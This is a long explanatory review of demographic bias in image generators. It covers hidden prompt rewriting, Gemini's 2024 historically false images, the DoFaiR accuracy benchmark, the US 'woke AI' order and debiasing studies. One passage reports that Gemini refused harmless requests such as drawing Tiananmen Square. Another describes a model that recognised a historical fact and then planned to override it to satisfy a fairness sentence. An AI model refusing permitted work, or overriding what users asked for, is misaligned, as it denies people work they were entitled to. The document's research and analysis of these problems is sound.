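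Each pair of pictures came from the same scene, generator and settings, with only the prompt wording changed, so a consistent difference between the two sets must come from the rewriting. If koalas appear with both prompts, the generator already associates Australia with them, but if they appear only with the rewritten prompt, the rewriting introduced them.

The main test used prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English, because translating a prompt can change the picture too. A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions. The table gives the share of descriptions that contained some of the most affected words.

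| Word | Place | Generator | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "union" (as in Union Jack) | UK | FLUX.2 | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| "decker" (as in double-decker) | UK | SDXL | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| "desert" | Australia | FLUX.2 | 0% | 14.3% |
| "kurta" | India | FLUX.2 | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| "suburban" | US | FLUX.2 | 1.8% | 12.9% |

In each generator, rewriting made 13 to 15 words significantly more common and only one or two less common. In seven of the eight combinations of country and generator, it also moved the pictures further from those made with a prompt that named no place. The exception was India in SDXL, where the original prompts already produced pictures strongly marked as Indian. Both generators associated India with things such as bindis or dhotis even without rewriting, and rewriting added others, such as marigolds.

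Urman and colleagues report that flattening also rose in the pictures, but the word counts are more convincing. Some of the picture scores exceed 1, which their formula doesn't allow, so they aren't comparable with the prompt scores.

A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of language from that of rewriting. It compared prompts in German, French or Italian with the same prompts in English, and then with rewritten English prompts. Changing the language mostly added unrelated objects, such as billboards, while rewriting added lederhosen and fondue.

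This is good evidence that a rewriter can cause stereotypes, but it covers one small rewriter, five countries and two generators that OpenAI doesn't use. The rewritten prompts were also more detailed than the originals. Testing a second rewriter, told to add the same amount of detail without clichés, would show whether the stereotypes are avoidable. Across the three commercial systems, only 33–46% of the visually distinctive words were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts, so the generators probably added much of what distinguished places in the pictures.

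In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) studied GPT and DALL-E models and found more geographic diversity in the rewritten prompts than in the images. This is compatible with the previous result, although the two seem to conflict. A rewriter can narrow what the user asked for, and the generator can then narrow it again by drawing the same typical feature each time.

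### What outsiders can't see

Even when a system returns its rewritten prompt, outsiders see the words used for one picture but not the instructions that produced those words, and they have to trust that the generator received the same text. Neither Balestri nor Weinmann and colleagues analysed rewritten prompts, so they can report what the systems drew but not which step was responsible for the results.

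How researchers access a system can also affect the results. OpenAI warned in 2023 that ChatGPT and the API could give different results because they had different safeguards. Balestri used APIs, and Weinmann and colleagues used Bing, so their findings may not match what people see in ChatGPT or the Gemini app.

Companies can also change a system without announcing it. The forum's version of DALL-E 3's instructions required the rewriter to state every person's descent and gender, but it stated neither in Baum and Villasenor's 20 prompts for a successful person. In January 2025, Urman and colleagues sent DALL-E 3 the prompt "a family" and got back an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. OpenAI may have changed the instructions between these tests, or the language model may have followed them unevenly, and the two can't be told apart from the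 prompts.

Repeating an audit helps only if the researchers compare the rounds. Weinmann and colleagues collected pictures twice so that a brief fluctuation wouldn't decide the result, but combined the two rounds in their main analysis. Four weeks is also a short time to catch an update.

It is hard to tell from pictures alone whether a company changed the prompt wording or the model. OpenAI did both in 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that removing explicit images from the training data had sometimes led models to generate more men and fewer women, and describes a technique to counter this. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed some of those filters, partly to reduce the bias against women, and also changed ChatGPT's instructions. Comparing DALL-E 2's pictures with DALL-E 3's would therefore mix the effects of new training data, a new model and new wording.

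Kayser-Bril gives an example of the same difficulty. In mid-2023, researchers could not get DALL-E to draw a dark-skinned doctor treating light-skinned children, but a few months later it could. He suggests that prompt rewriting may help produce this kind of diversity. But the researchers had asked for the doctor's skin tone explicitly, so the change is at least as likely to have come from a model that follows prompts better.

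### Whether to show users the rewritten prompt

People can correct a rewritten prompt only if the system shows it to them. A user who reads "a koala in the foreground" can delete it, and a newspaper editor who sees the prompt can tell whether the generator or the rewriter chose a person's ethnicity. Auditors also need the rewritten prompt to find the source of a problem, because retraining a generator won't remove the Sydney Opera House from its pictures if the rewriter keeps adding it to prompts. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist in 2022 that without openness about the method, people can only speculate about it.

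Companies have plausible reasons to hide the rewritten prompts. Rewriting also enforces content rules, for instance by removing the names of public figures, and showing which words were removed could help someone get around those rules. Urman and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that people could use their tools to reverse-engineer rewriters or to produce stereotyped images on purpose, but they think the benefits of openness are greater. A company might also want to protect its methods from competitors or spare users a long paragraph they didn't write.

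These reasons are weaker when the text is available anyway. Anyone who could use DALL-E 3's API could read its rewritten prompts, and anyone who asked ChatGPT could read the instructions. Leaving the rewritten prompts out of the regular interface mainly affected ordinary users, who were the least likely to know that their prompts were being rewritten.

Developers on OpenAI's forum disagreed about how much they needed to know about the prompt rewriting. One wanted OpenAI to publicise it so that developers could decide whether to use it. Another replied that they could already look at the pictures and switch models if they didn't like them. That check works for something visible in a single picture, such as a koala, but not for a demographic skew, which appears only across many pictures.

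For the same reason, showing users each rewritten prompt would not be enough. A user who saw "a South Asian woman" in a prompt would know why one picture looked as it did, but not how often the system adds that description. OpenAI's spokesperson gave more useful information in 2022 by naming the world's population as the target, which others could then dispute. A company could publish its target alongside the prompts and let users turn the rewriting off, which Urman and colleagues say users typically can't do.

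For now, auditors can see rewritten prompts only if the company chooses to return them. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator in their audit, but around March 2026, before they could collect the data, it began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt.

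## When added diversity contradicts the facts

A diverse mix of people that suits the prompt "a firefighter" can be wrong for "a German soldier from 1943". Google's chatbot Gemini made this mistake in February 2024, and after a public outcry Google stopped it from generating images of people for about six months. The episode prompted research into how fairness wording affects historical accuracy, and US politicians later cited it in federal policy.

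### What Gemini drew

Google added image generation to Gemini, using its Imagen 2 model, about three weeks before the complaints spread. Adi Robertson's report for The Verge, *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, describes a former Google employee who asked for pictures of Swedish and American women and got what looked like mostly or only women of colour. Other users then tried historical subjects. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post in which a request for a Founding Father produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man. The same account posted images of a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as pope.

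People who posted these pictures were often looking for failures, and the Associated Press could not verify the prompts behind some of the best-known ones (*Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes ‘overcompensate’ for diversity*, 2024). Reporters' own tests gave mixed results. When Robertson asked for "the Founding Fathers", Gemini drew almost only white men. The prompt "A US senator from the 1800s" produced what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. When a colleague asked for a German soldier from 1943, Gemini drew what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

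Gemini was just as inconsistent with prompts that didn't specify race. Before Google switched the feature off, a Washington Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher, a gay couple and three other such subjects, and got white people each time. Gemini thus sometimes added diversity to historical scenes but not to open prompts, which may be the opposite of what Google intended.

### Google's explanation

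Google paused the feature on February 22. The next day Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed two faults. First, Google's tuning to make Gemini show a range of people made no exception for prompts that clearly called for particular people. Google had added the tuning because users around the world might want a range of people in a picture of football players or someone walking a dog. Second, Gemini had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. The Associated Press found that it would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square.

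Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, did not explain what the tuning involved. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributes the problem to prompt rewriting. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might have been adding words to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Another possibility, she said, was that Google was making more pictures than it showed and moving those with darker-skinned people to the front.

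In Robertson's test, Gemini introduced its pictures as "diverse US senators from the 1800s", although she had not used the word "diverse". This favours the first explanation, because a program that only reordered finished pictures would not need to change the description. It is only a hint, since Google could also have trained the language model to word its descriptions this way.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note reviewed by NPR (2024) that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable", and promised better testing and changes to how Google launches products. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, using the newer Imagen 3 model, starting with paying subscribers writing in English. It would still not generate pictures of minors or photorealistic, identifiable people. Google mentioned technical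 improvements and better evaluation sets, but did not explain how Gemini would distinguish a prompt for "a senator" from one for "a senator in 1850".

Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's Imagine generator, like Google's, drew criticism for depicting the Founding Fathers as racially diverse.

### DoFaiR measures the loss of accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Yixin Wan and colleagues used a benchmark called DoFaiR to measure how often fairness wording distorts history, something screenshots can't show. One of them, Kai-Wei Chang, had also worked on ENTIGEN.

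For the benchmark, GPT-4o listed historical events from 1700 onward in six parts of the world, along with a group of people who took part in each. A program then searched Wikipedia for evidence about those people, and GPT-4o used the results to label which racial groups or genders took part and which was the largest. This produced 756 fact-checked pairs of event and group, 600 for race and 156 for gender. Two annotators checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

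Wan and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the faces of representative people from each group. They repeated the requests with each of two fairness wordings, "from diverse racial groups" (or "gender groups") and ENTIGEN's "if all individuals can be a … irrespective of" their race or gender. FairFace then assigned every face it found to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

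Two of the benchmark's measures matter most here, and both are averages over all pictures:

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly absent) / all groups

excess diversity = (groups shown − groups that took part) / all groups

If everyone at an event was white but the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, one of the seven groups is correctly present and four are correctly absent, so accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. Excess diversity is 2/7, or 29%. If the picture shows only Black people, accuracy is still 71%, but excess diversity is zero because the number of groups is right. A separate accuracy score for the largest group detects this error.

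Adding a fairness sentence to the prompt made DALL-E 3's pictures less accurate. For race, accuracy fell from 64.90% to 56.63% with the "diverse groups" wording and to 56.39% with ENTIGEN's. Accuracy on the largest racial group fell from 77% to 72%. Excess diversity rose from 19% to 28% and 31%, so the average picture went from 1.3 racial groups too many to about two.

In the race tests, the fairness wording increased the number of racial groups in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. But some events did involve people of several races, so adding a group could make a picture more accurate.

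### The headline figures

Wan and colleagues report that, on average across the two wordings, divergence from the true level of diversity rose by 181.66% and accuracy fell by 11.03%. Both are relative changes. The first is the mean of four increases for DALL-E 3: 50% and 63% for race, and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender figures dominate the mean because excess gender diversity started at only 5.2%, so a rise to about 21% is a large relative increase. For race alone, the average rise is 57%.

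The gender results also contain a probable copying error. With the "diverse groups" wording, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have the same scores to two decimal places on all four measures. If the DALL-E 3 row is the wrong one, the 181.66% figure is wrong too.

The 11.03% figure matches the relative fall for ENTIGEN's gender wording alone, from 78.36% to 69.72%. Averaging all four falls gives 11.35%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

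A bigger problem is that the accuracy measure gives higher scores to generators that draw few groups. By the benchmark's counts, an average event in the race tests involved about 2.3 of the seven groups. A generator that drew only white people for every event, including those in Africa and Asia, would score about 72%, higher than any of DALL-E 3's results. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a picture looks historically plausible. FairFace's errors lower them further, because one mislabelled face in a crowd adds a group that isn't there.

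The comparison with and without fairness wording is more trustworthy, since the same faults affect both conditions. However, OpenAI's API rewrites prompts for DALL-E 3, so even the unmodified prompts may have had some diversity added. This rewriting can't be the main reason for the low starting score, because Stable Diffusion has no such rewriter and started at 63.70%.

### Reasoning, recall and retrieval

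Wan and colleagues tried three ways to restore accuracy while keeping the fairness sentence. In each, a language model processes the request before DALL-E 3 generates the image.

The plain chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to think step by step but none to consider history. In some cases, the model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, then generated a plan to change this to satisfy the fairness sentence.

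The second method prompts the model to state what the racial or gender mix was. The model answers from memory and turns its answer into an instruction, which the program adds to the image generator's prompt. The third method searches Wikipedia first, and the model reasons step by step about the passages before writing the instruction.

The table gives DALL-E 3's accuracy on the groups that took part, in percent.

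| Prompt | Race, "diverse groups" | Race, ENTIGEN wording | Gender, "diverse groups" | Gender, ENTIGEN wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness sentence | 64.90 | 64.90 | 78.36 | 78.36 |
| Fairness sentence | 56.63 | 56.39 | 71.68 (doubtful) | 69.72 |
| With reasoning | 64.81 | 62.92 | 70.00 | 71.83 |
| With recalled facts | 66.09 | 60.89 | 80.22 | 78.08 |
| With retrieved facts | 68.55 | 69.46 | 77.50 | 79.25 |

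Wan and colleagues describe chain of thought as a failure. That is too harsh for race, where it recovered nearly all of the loss with one wording and about three-quarters with the other. For gender, it recovered little or nothing. With only 156 gender pairs, differences of two or three points may be due to chance, but the gap between chain of thought and the two fact-based methods is larger than that.

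Recalled facts worked well for gender but unevenly for race. With ENTIGEN's wording, they did worse on race than plain reasoning did. Retrieval was the most consistent, exceeding the original accuracy for race with both wordings and roughly matching it for gender. It also reduced excess racial diversity to 14–15%, below the 19% that DALL-E 3 produced without a fairness sentence.

However, retrieval had an advantage in this test because it used the same kind of Wikipedia search that had produced the answer key. If Wikipedia was wrong or GPT-4o misread it, the same mistake could appear in both, though the human check suggests that such mistakes were uncommon. A more practical worry is that retrieval may work less well for events that Wikipedia covers badly, and the benchmark leaves out events for which the search found no evidence.

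The remedies also need a generator that can follow long instructions. Wan and colleagues tested them only on DALL-E 3 because Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced faces too distorted for FairFace to detect reliably.

### Telling historical prompts from open ones

DoFaiR contains only historical prompts. A system that never added diversity could do well on it, so a good score doesn't show that the system can tell when diversity is appropriate. A better test would pair "a US senator" with "a US senator from the 1800s" and check that the people vary in the first case and fit the historical record in the second. Ordinary prompt-matching scores would miss historical errors, because a picture of an Asian woman in a Wehrmacht uniform still matches the words "a German soldier from 1943".

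Wan and colleagues could not run DoFaiR on Gemini, which was not generating images of people at the time. Later audits of commercial systems have mostly used open prompts, and their results point to the opposite problem, too little racial variety. Baum and Villasenor found this in DALL-E 3 in 2024, and Balestri found it in Gemini in early 2026.

Gemini therefore no longer seems to add much racial variety when given open prompts, the case in which Raghavan defended doing so. Google may have weakened the original adjustment to avoid another embarrassment, but the change could also come from a new model with different training data. Neither audit shows how current systems respond to prompts about history.

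### Equal shares, present reality or the user's intent

If a rewriter uses the same distribution of groups, q, for every prompt, it will eventually produce images of women in the nineteenth-century Senate. Almost nobody in the Gemini dispute defended that result. The disagreement is about how q should depend on the prompt. Robertson quotes a person who shared the pictures of German soldiers but still thought it good to show diversity "in certain cases".

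One option is for images to match the place and time in the prompt. Baum and Villasenor argue that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people who typically live there, and they warn against automatically maximising diversity. An advantage of this target is that others can check it. But Baum and Villasenor also want images of "successful people" to vary in ethnicity, gender and age, which could conflict with statistics from a society where success is unequally distributed.

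Real statistics are also hard to reproduce in the few pictures a user sees. Robertson raises this problem for "an American woman", where a small set of portraits has to represent a varied population. Suppose 60% of the women in a country are white. A random draw of four would include no white women about 2.6% of the time, so one such set proves little, but several in a row would be strong evidence that the system favours other groups.

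Raghavan's answer is to go by what the user evidently wants. A request for someone walking a dog should produce a range of people, while a request for "a Black teacher", "a white veterinarian" or a particular historical setting should produce what it describes. This rule covers both complaints about Gemini, that its historical images were false and that it was hard to get it to draw white people.

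It is harder to apply when the intent isn't clear. "A Viking" could be for a school textbook or for a fantasy game with a mixed cast. Viewers can also be wrong about the facts. The Washington Post points out that women cannot become pope, but that several cardinals then considered possible successors to Pope Francis were Black. It also cites archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. A system that turned off added diversity for every historical prompt would get some of these cases wrong too.

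FairT2I's temperature rule shows why the choice of q matters. If its scores came from historical shares, women would never appear among senators of the 1800s. But a temperature of 2 would raise a group that made up 1% of a population to about 9% of the pictures. A temperature of 1 is safer for historical prompts if reliable figures exist.

Not all arguments for accuracy are conservative. Robertson argues that inventing diverse senators erases a history of discrimination by hiding the fact that women and most people of colour could not hold such offices. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, asks the more basic question of whether there is a right way to generate fake pictures of Nazis. Correct demographics would not make a picture of an invented soldier historical evidence, and might make the picture more convincing.

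Mitchell would rather fix the training data than adjust the results afterwards. Training on better-captioned historical pictures could help a generator depict the 1850 Senate accurately, but someone would still have to decide who should appear for "a senator" with no date. The user's intent seems the most defensible guide for that decision, with the historical facts as the default whenever a prompt names a real period or event. The system should also display the assumptions behind each image so that a game designer, for example, can ask for something else.

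### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes these changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. It doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the passage with Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine. If hidden prompt rewriting caused the errors, the order's explanation is at least partly wrong.

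Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy when a user asks for factual information. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents. Disclosing an instruction to diversify people might therefore keep it from breaking the rule.

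The order defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses, although its first example concerns pictures. On December 11, 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought issued the procurement guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing rules by March 11, 2026. For image tools, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. The guidance includes system prompts in an optional, more detailed review. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

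The order's supporters argue that the government should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda, and that setting conditions on its own purchases interferes less with private companies than general regulation would. Gemini's historically false images, which resulted from an adjustment that users could not see, lend this argument some support. Critics see a broader political aim, and Gizmodo's *Can MechaHitler Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test* places the order within the administration's "ongoing war with DEI". Merve Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

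The order also treats deliberate and accidental skew differently. Its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which is broad enough to cover adding "female" to half of all prompts for a CEO. But the neutrality principle restricts only judgments that developers build in intentionally, so a generator that draws every CEO as a white man because of its training data would not clearly violate it.

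## What stays skewed after the prompt is changed

Because a changed prompt leaves the generator's associations in place, critics conclude that prompt-based debiasing only covers up the problem. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about hidden biases is one version of this charge. The charge also makes three claims about the pictures, which researchers can test:

- Attributes that the new prompt doesn't mention stay skewed or become more so.
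- The skew returns under prompts that the debiasing tests didn't include.
- Generators still give different groups different roles, clothes and surroundings, even when each group appears equally often.

### Attributes the prompt doesn't mention

Park and colleagues tested FairPro on the COMPBIAS benchmark. This benchmark helps test the first claim because some of its prompts name one attribute and are scored only on the others. On average, naming one attribute increased the skew in the rest. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

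When the vision-language model InternVL3 scored the pictures, the average score rose for five of six generators, for instance from 0.773 to 0.821 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It fell slightly for FLUX.1-Kontext, from 0.837 to 0.830. Separate scores for two of the generators show that the increase was uneven.

| Attribute | SANA1.5, neutral → one attribute named | Qwen-Image, neutral → one attribute named |
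|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.899 → 0.940 | 0.904 → 0.909 |
| Age | 0.793 → 0.756 | 0.823 → 0.786 |
| Ethnicity | 0.773 → 0.881 | 0.725 → 0.828 |
| Appearance | 0.916 → 0.884 | 0.939 → 0.930 |

Only ethnicity became much more skewed in both generators, while age and appearance became slightly less skewed. A rewriter that names only gender therefore risks making the people in the images more alike in ethnicity. FairPro mostly avoided this. On prompts that named one attribute, it lowered the ethnicity score to 0.751 in SANA1.5 and 0.716 in Qwen-Image, but the appearance scores rose slightly.

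Naming a race in the prompt can also change the share of women in the images. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that shares a lead author with VersusDebias, gives the full figures for the earlier tennis player example. In SDXL-Turbo, "tennis player" produced 50.9% women. Specifying a white player produced 56.3%, a Black player 40.0%, an East Asian player 35.3% and a South Asian player 21.9%. A rewriter that named these four groups equally often would lower the overall share of women to about 38%.

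This example comes from adding race words to a prompt, but *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) tested a debiasing method. The study used ITI-GEN, which learns artificial prompt tokens from photographs, on Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of 26 occupations. It corrected eight attributes one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity, clothing and body type. The targeted skew usually fell, but other attributes got worse in over 29% of cases. That percentage doesn't show how large the changes were, and some of them may be due to chance.

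Researchers can predict many of these side effects in advance. To estimate how balancing gender would affect age, Shukla and colleagues generate pictures of male and female musicians, pool them in equal numbers and compare their ages with those in pictures of "a musician". They write the result as

sensitivity = distance from the age target before − distance after

so a negative number means that balancing gender makes age more skewed. For athletes, balancing ethnicity gave a gender sensitivity of −0.40, because most of the South Asian athletes were men. Across occupations, the estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with what happened after ITI-GEN. The correlation was 0.95 for prompt rewriting, which is unsurprising because the estimates came from much the same prompts.

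Their own method, InterMit, uses these estimates to decide which attribute to name next. It then writes prompts for every combination of the attributes chosen so far and stops when the overall skew is low enough. On random sets of two to five attributes, it left an average skew of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN, and needed to correct an average of 2.38 attributes instead of 3.15. The comparison favours InterMit somewhat, since ITI-GEN was not designed for more than three attributes at once. Still, InterMit only changes prompts, so at least some of the side effects come from incomplete rewriting rather than a limit on what prompts can achieve.

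### Ignorance and discrimination

A generator can draw too many white people in two ways. Luo and colleagues call it ignorance when the generator draws them too often whatever the prompt, and discrimination when it draws them too often for "a rich person" and too seldom for "a poor person". More varied training images might fix ignorance, but fixing discrimination requires breaking the association between a group and an idea.

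BiasIG contains 47,040 prompts covering 179 occupations, 11 kinds of social relation and 12 pairs of opposite characteristics such as "rich" and "poor". Luo and colleagues used it to test eight generators, plus three debiasing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with eight pictures per prompt. They labelled the pictures with a vision-language model they had trained to recognise sex, race and age. It was 97.9% accurate on 1,000 generated images.

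The implicit bias score measures how close the people drawn for neutral prompts come to world population figures or US labour statistics. The manifestation factor separates the two kinds of skew. It starts at 50 and changes for each pair of opposite prompts by an amount proportional to

(p − p′)² + (q − q′)²

where p and q are a group's shares in the pictures for the favourable and unfavourable prompts, and p′ and q′ are the target shares. The amount is added if the two shares miss their targets in opposite directions, and subtracted if they miss in the same direction. A factor above 50 therefore indicates discrimination.

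| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Implicit bias score (higher is better) | Manifestation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.64 | 64.03 |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 58.34 |
| PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 57.59 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.29 | 55.92 |

PreciseDebias, which adds demographic words to prompts in preset proportions, had the best implicit bias score. The gain is larger than it looks because the score can't fall below 50, and a generator that drew only men for an occupation with an even target would still get 85. For one such occupation, a rise from 86.64 to 93.44 would mean that the share of men fell from about 96% to 78%, which is a large improvement but still a clear majority.

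The manifestation factor moves towards 50 whenever the overall skew shrinks, because its formula squares the distance from the target. The factor would have fallen by as much as it did if PreciseDebias had made every deviation about 26% smaller and left the pattern unchanged. The lower factors therefore do not necessarily show a weaker tendency to discriminate, which is how Luo and colleagues interpret them.

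### Skew that returns under other prompts

Most debiasing tests use short prompts about one person, which can make a system look fairer than it is. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for images of two people, one in a stereotypically male job and one in a stereotypically female job. Their stereotype score runs from −100 to 100, where zero means the people shown match and contradict the stereotype equally often.

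With one person per picture, DALL-E 3 scored only 10, but this was because it drew mostly women, who made up about 65% of the people in stereotypically male jobs and 75% in stereotypically female ones. With two people per picture, the score rose to 47. Men filled about 75% of the stereotypically male jobs, and women about 73% of the stereotypically female ones. The one-person tests did not show how strongly the generator sorted men and women by job when both could appear.

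Simple prompt interventions sometimes replaced these stereotypes with the opposite ones. Wan and Chang had more success with FairCritic, in which a language model checks the pictures for bias and adds specific feedback to the next prompt. It lowered the score to 2. For pairs in which one person outranked the other, such as a manager and an assistant, the score fell from 19 to 5. Prompt changes can therefore reduce this skew too, if they are based on a check of the generated pictures.

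Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, searched for such weaknesses automatically. Their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, has a language model write a prompt one word or word piece at a time without mentioning the attribute under test. At each step, it considers several continuations and keeps those with the highest values of

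log P(s) + λ · log P(a | s)

Here s is the prompt so far, P(s) is the language model's score for how natural it is, and P(a | s) is the chance that the resulting picture shows group a, such as men. Simple classifiers estimate this chance from the generator's internal activity, averaged over several random starts. A larger λ puts more weight on finding skew and less on natural wording.

The researchers ran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions of it. One was fine-tuned with Shen and colleagues' 2023 method, which adds a small set of trained weights to the text encoder. The other used DiffLens, which adjusts the model's internal features while it makes a picture. For each test, the researchers wrote 100 prompts, removed those that revealed gender and made ten pictures from each of the rest. The table gives the percentage of men.

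| Source of the prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list of occupations | 53 | 49 | 31 |
| Language model | 69 | 59 | 44 |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85 | 73 | 46 |
| Search for prompts that favour men | 91 | 76 | 67 |

The original model's average of 53% men is misleading because occupations it pictures mostly as men offset those it pictures mostly as women. According to Plitsis and colleagues, the fine-tuned model's 49% comes from real balancing on occupation prompts, but a search for prompts that favour men still raised it to 76%. The search for prompts that favour women failed, producing 42% women compared with 51% on the standard list.

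The results for race are more worrying because the balance disappeared without any search. The fine-tuned model was trained to draw four racial groups equally. With the standard list, 28% of the people it drew were white and 23% were Black. With ordinary prompts from the language model, 48% were white and 13% were Black. Users vary their wording at least this much, so even those who aren't looking for skew would probably see it return.

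Subtle wording explains only part of these changes. The language model also chose the occupations, and it may have picked more of those that the generator associates with white men. Some of the example prompts also contain gender cues. One describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl accessory, and another mentions a doctor's commitment to "her patient's well-being". Other examples are better evidence that subtle wording matters. For instance, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

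Neither debiased model relied on prompt rewriting, and Plitsis and colleagues did not test the search on a rewriter. A rewriter that adds "female" to half of all prompts might resist the search better than fine-tuning does, because Stable Diffusion follows explicit gender words almost every time. It is more likely to fail on long prompts, which Peinl's rewriters often mangled. A fairness sentence protects less, because phrases such as "intense focus" can still influence whom the generator draws.

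### Moving people out of their workplaces

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether placing a worker in an unrelated setting, such as a nurse in a park, weakens the stereotype. It covered 92 occupations with three kinds of prompt. The first named only the occupation, the second added a related place and activity, and the third added unrelated ones. Four ordinary generators, FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, each made ten pictures for each of 1,656 prompts, or 66,240 in all. GPT-5-mini labelled the people, clothes, objects and scenery. On a sample of 1,200 pictures, its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators about 83% of the time.

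The strongest gender stereotypes hardly changed with the kind of prompt. Across the generators, nurses were women in 99% of pictures, carpenters were men in 97–100% and mechanics were men in 94–100%. Within each generator, these shares differed by at most eight percentage points between the three kinds of prompt. Kolli and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate persistent stereotypes, so other occupations may vary more.

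The headline result on unrelated settings depends on how the concentration of labels is calculated. The scale runs from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all the same). With all occupations pooled, unrelated settings raised concentration from 0.452 to 0.499. When each occupation was scored separately and the scores were averaged, concentration fell from 0.724 to 0.694. The unrelated settings made different occupations look more alike but did not, on average, strengthen the stereotype of each one. The pooled scores changed most for scenery and less for people.

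ContextBias suggests that users can't avoid a strong stereotype just by describing an unusual scene. It didn't test debiased models, so it can't show whether a remedy would still work in a different setting. Newer models won't necessarily help either. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, the share of white people rose from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the newer model's pictures also varied slightly more with the phrasing of the prompt.

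### Different objects and surroundings

Counting the men and women in generated pictures can't detect stereotypes in the rest of the picture. *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection* (2023) gave Stable Diffusion paired prompts such as "a man holding an item" and "a woman holding an item". The men more often appeared with ties, knives, trucks, baseball bats and bicycles, and the women with handbags, umbrellas, bowls, bottles and cups. If a prompt rewriter named men and women equally often, the pictures would be balanced by gender but would still show these differences.

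In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) ran a larger test on three early versions of Stable Diffusion. They took about 73,000 sentences, mostly captions of real photographs, and turned each into three prompts that differed only in using a neutral, feminine or masculine word, such as "person", "woman" or "man". The images for all three prompts started from the same random noise, so any consistent difference between them came from that word. An object-recognition system listed what was in each image.

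For each object, they calculated the share of its appearances that came from the masculine prompts:

score = appearances with masculine prompts / (appearances with masculine prompts + appearances with feminine prompts)

A score of 0.5 means no gender difference. In images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from one dataset's captions, "baseball team" scored 0.91 and "golfer" 0.86, while "family" scored 0.11, "salad" 0.22 and "child" 0.31. Some of the strongest differences were in clothing, such as bow ties and veils. Wu and colleagues don't claim that every difference is harmful.

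Pictures from neutral prompts were also consistently more like those from masculine prompts than those from feminine ones, in both layout and content. The same gap was already present in the text encoder's output. Adding "female" to a neutral prompt therefore tends to change the picture more than adding "male" does, which is one reason the mixture formula is only approximate.

In most of the datasets, Stable Diffusion drew the objects mentioned in the prompt about equally often for men and women, and the significant differences were in objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend naming more objects in the prompt. A prompt rewriter could use the same list of tools and activities for men and women, just as it can use preset shares of each gender. But it can't list everything in a scene, and a long list would override choices that the user meant to leave open.

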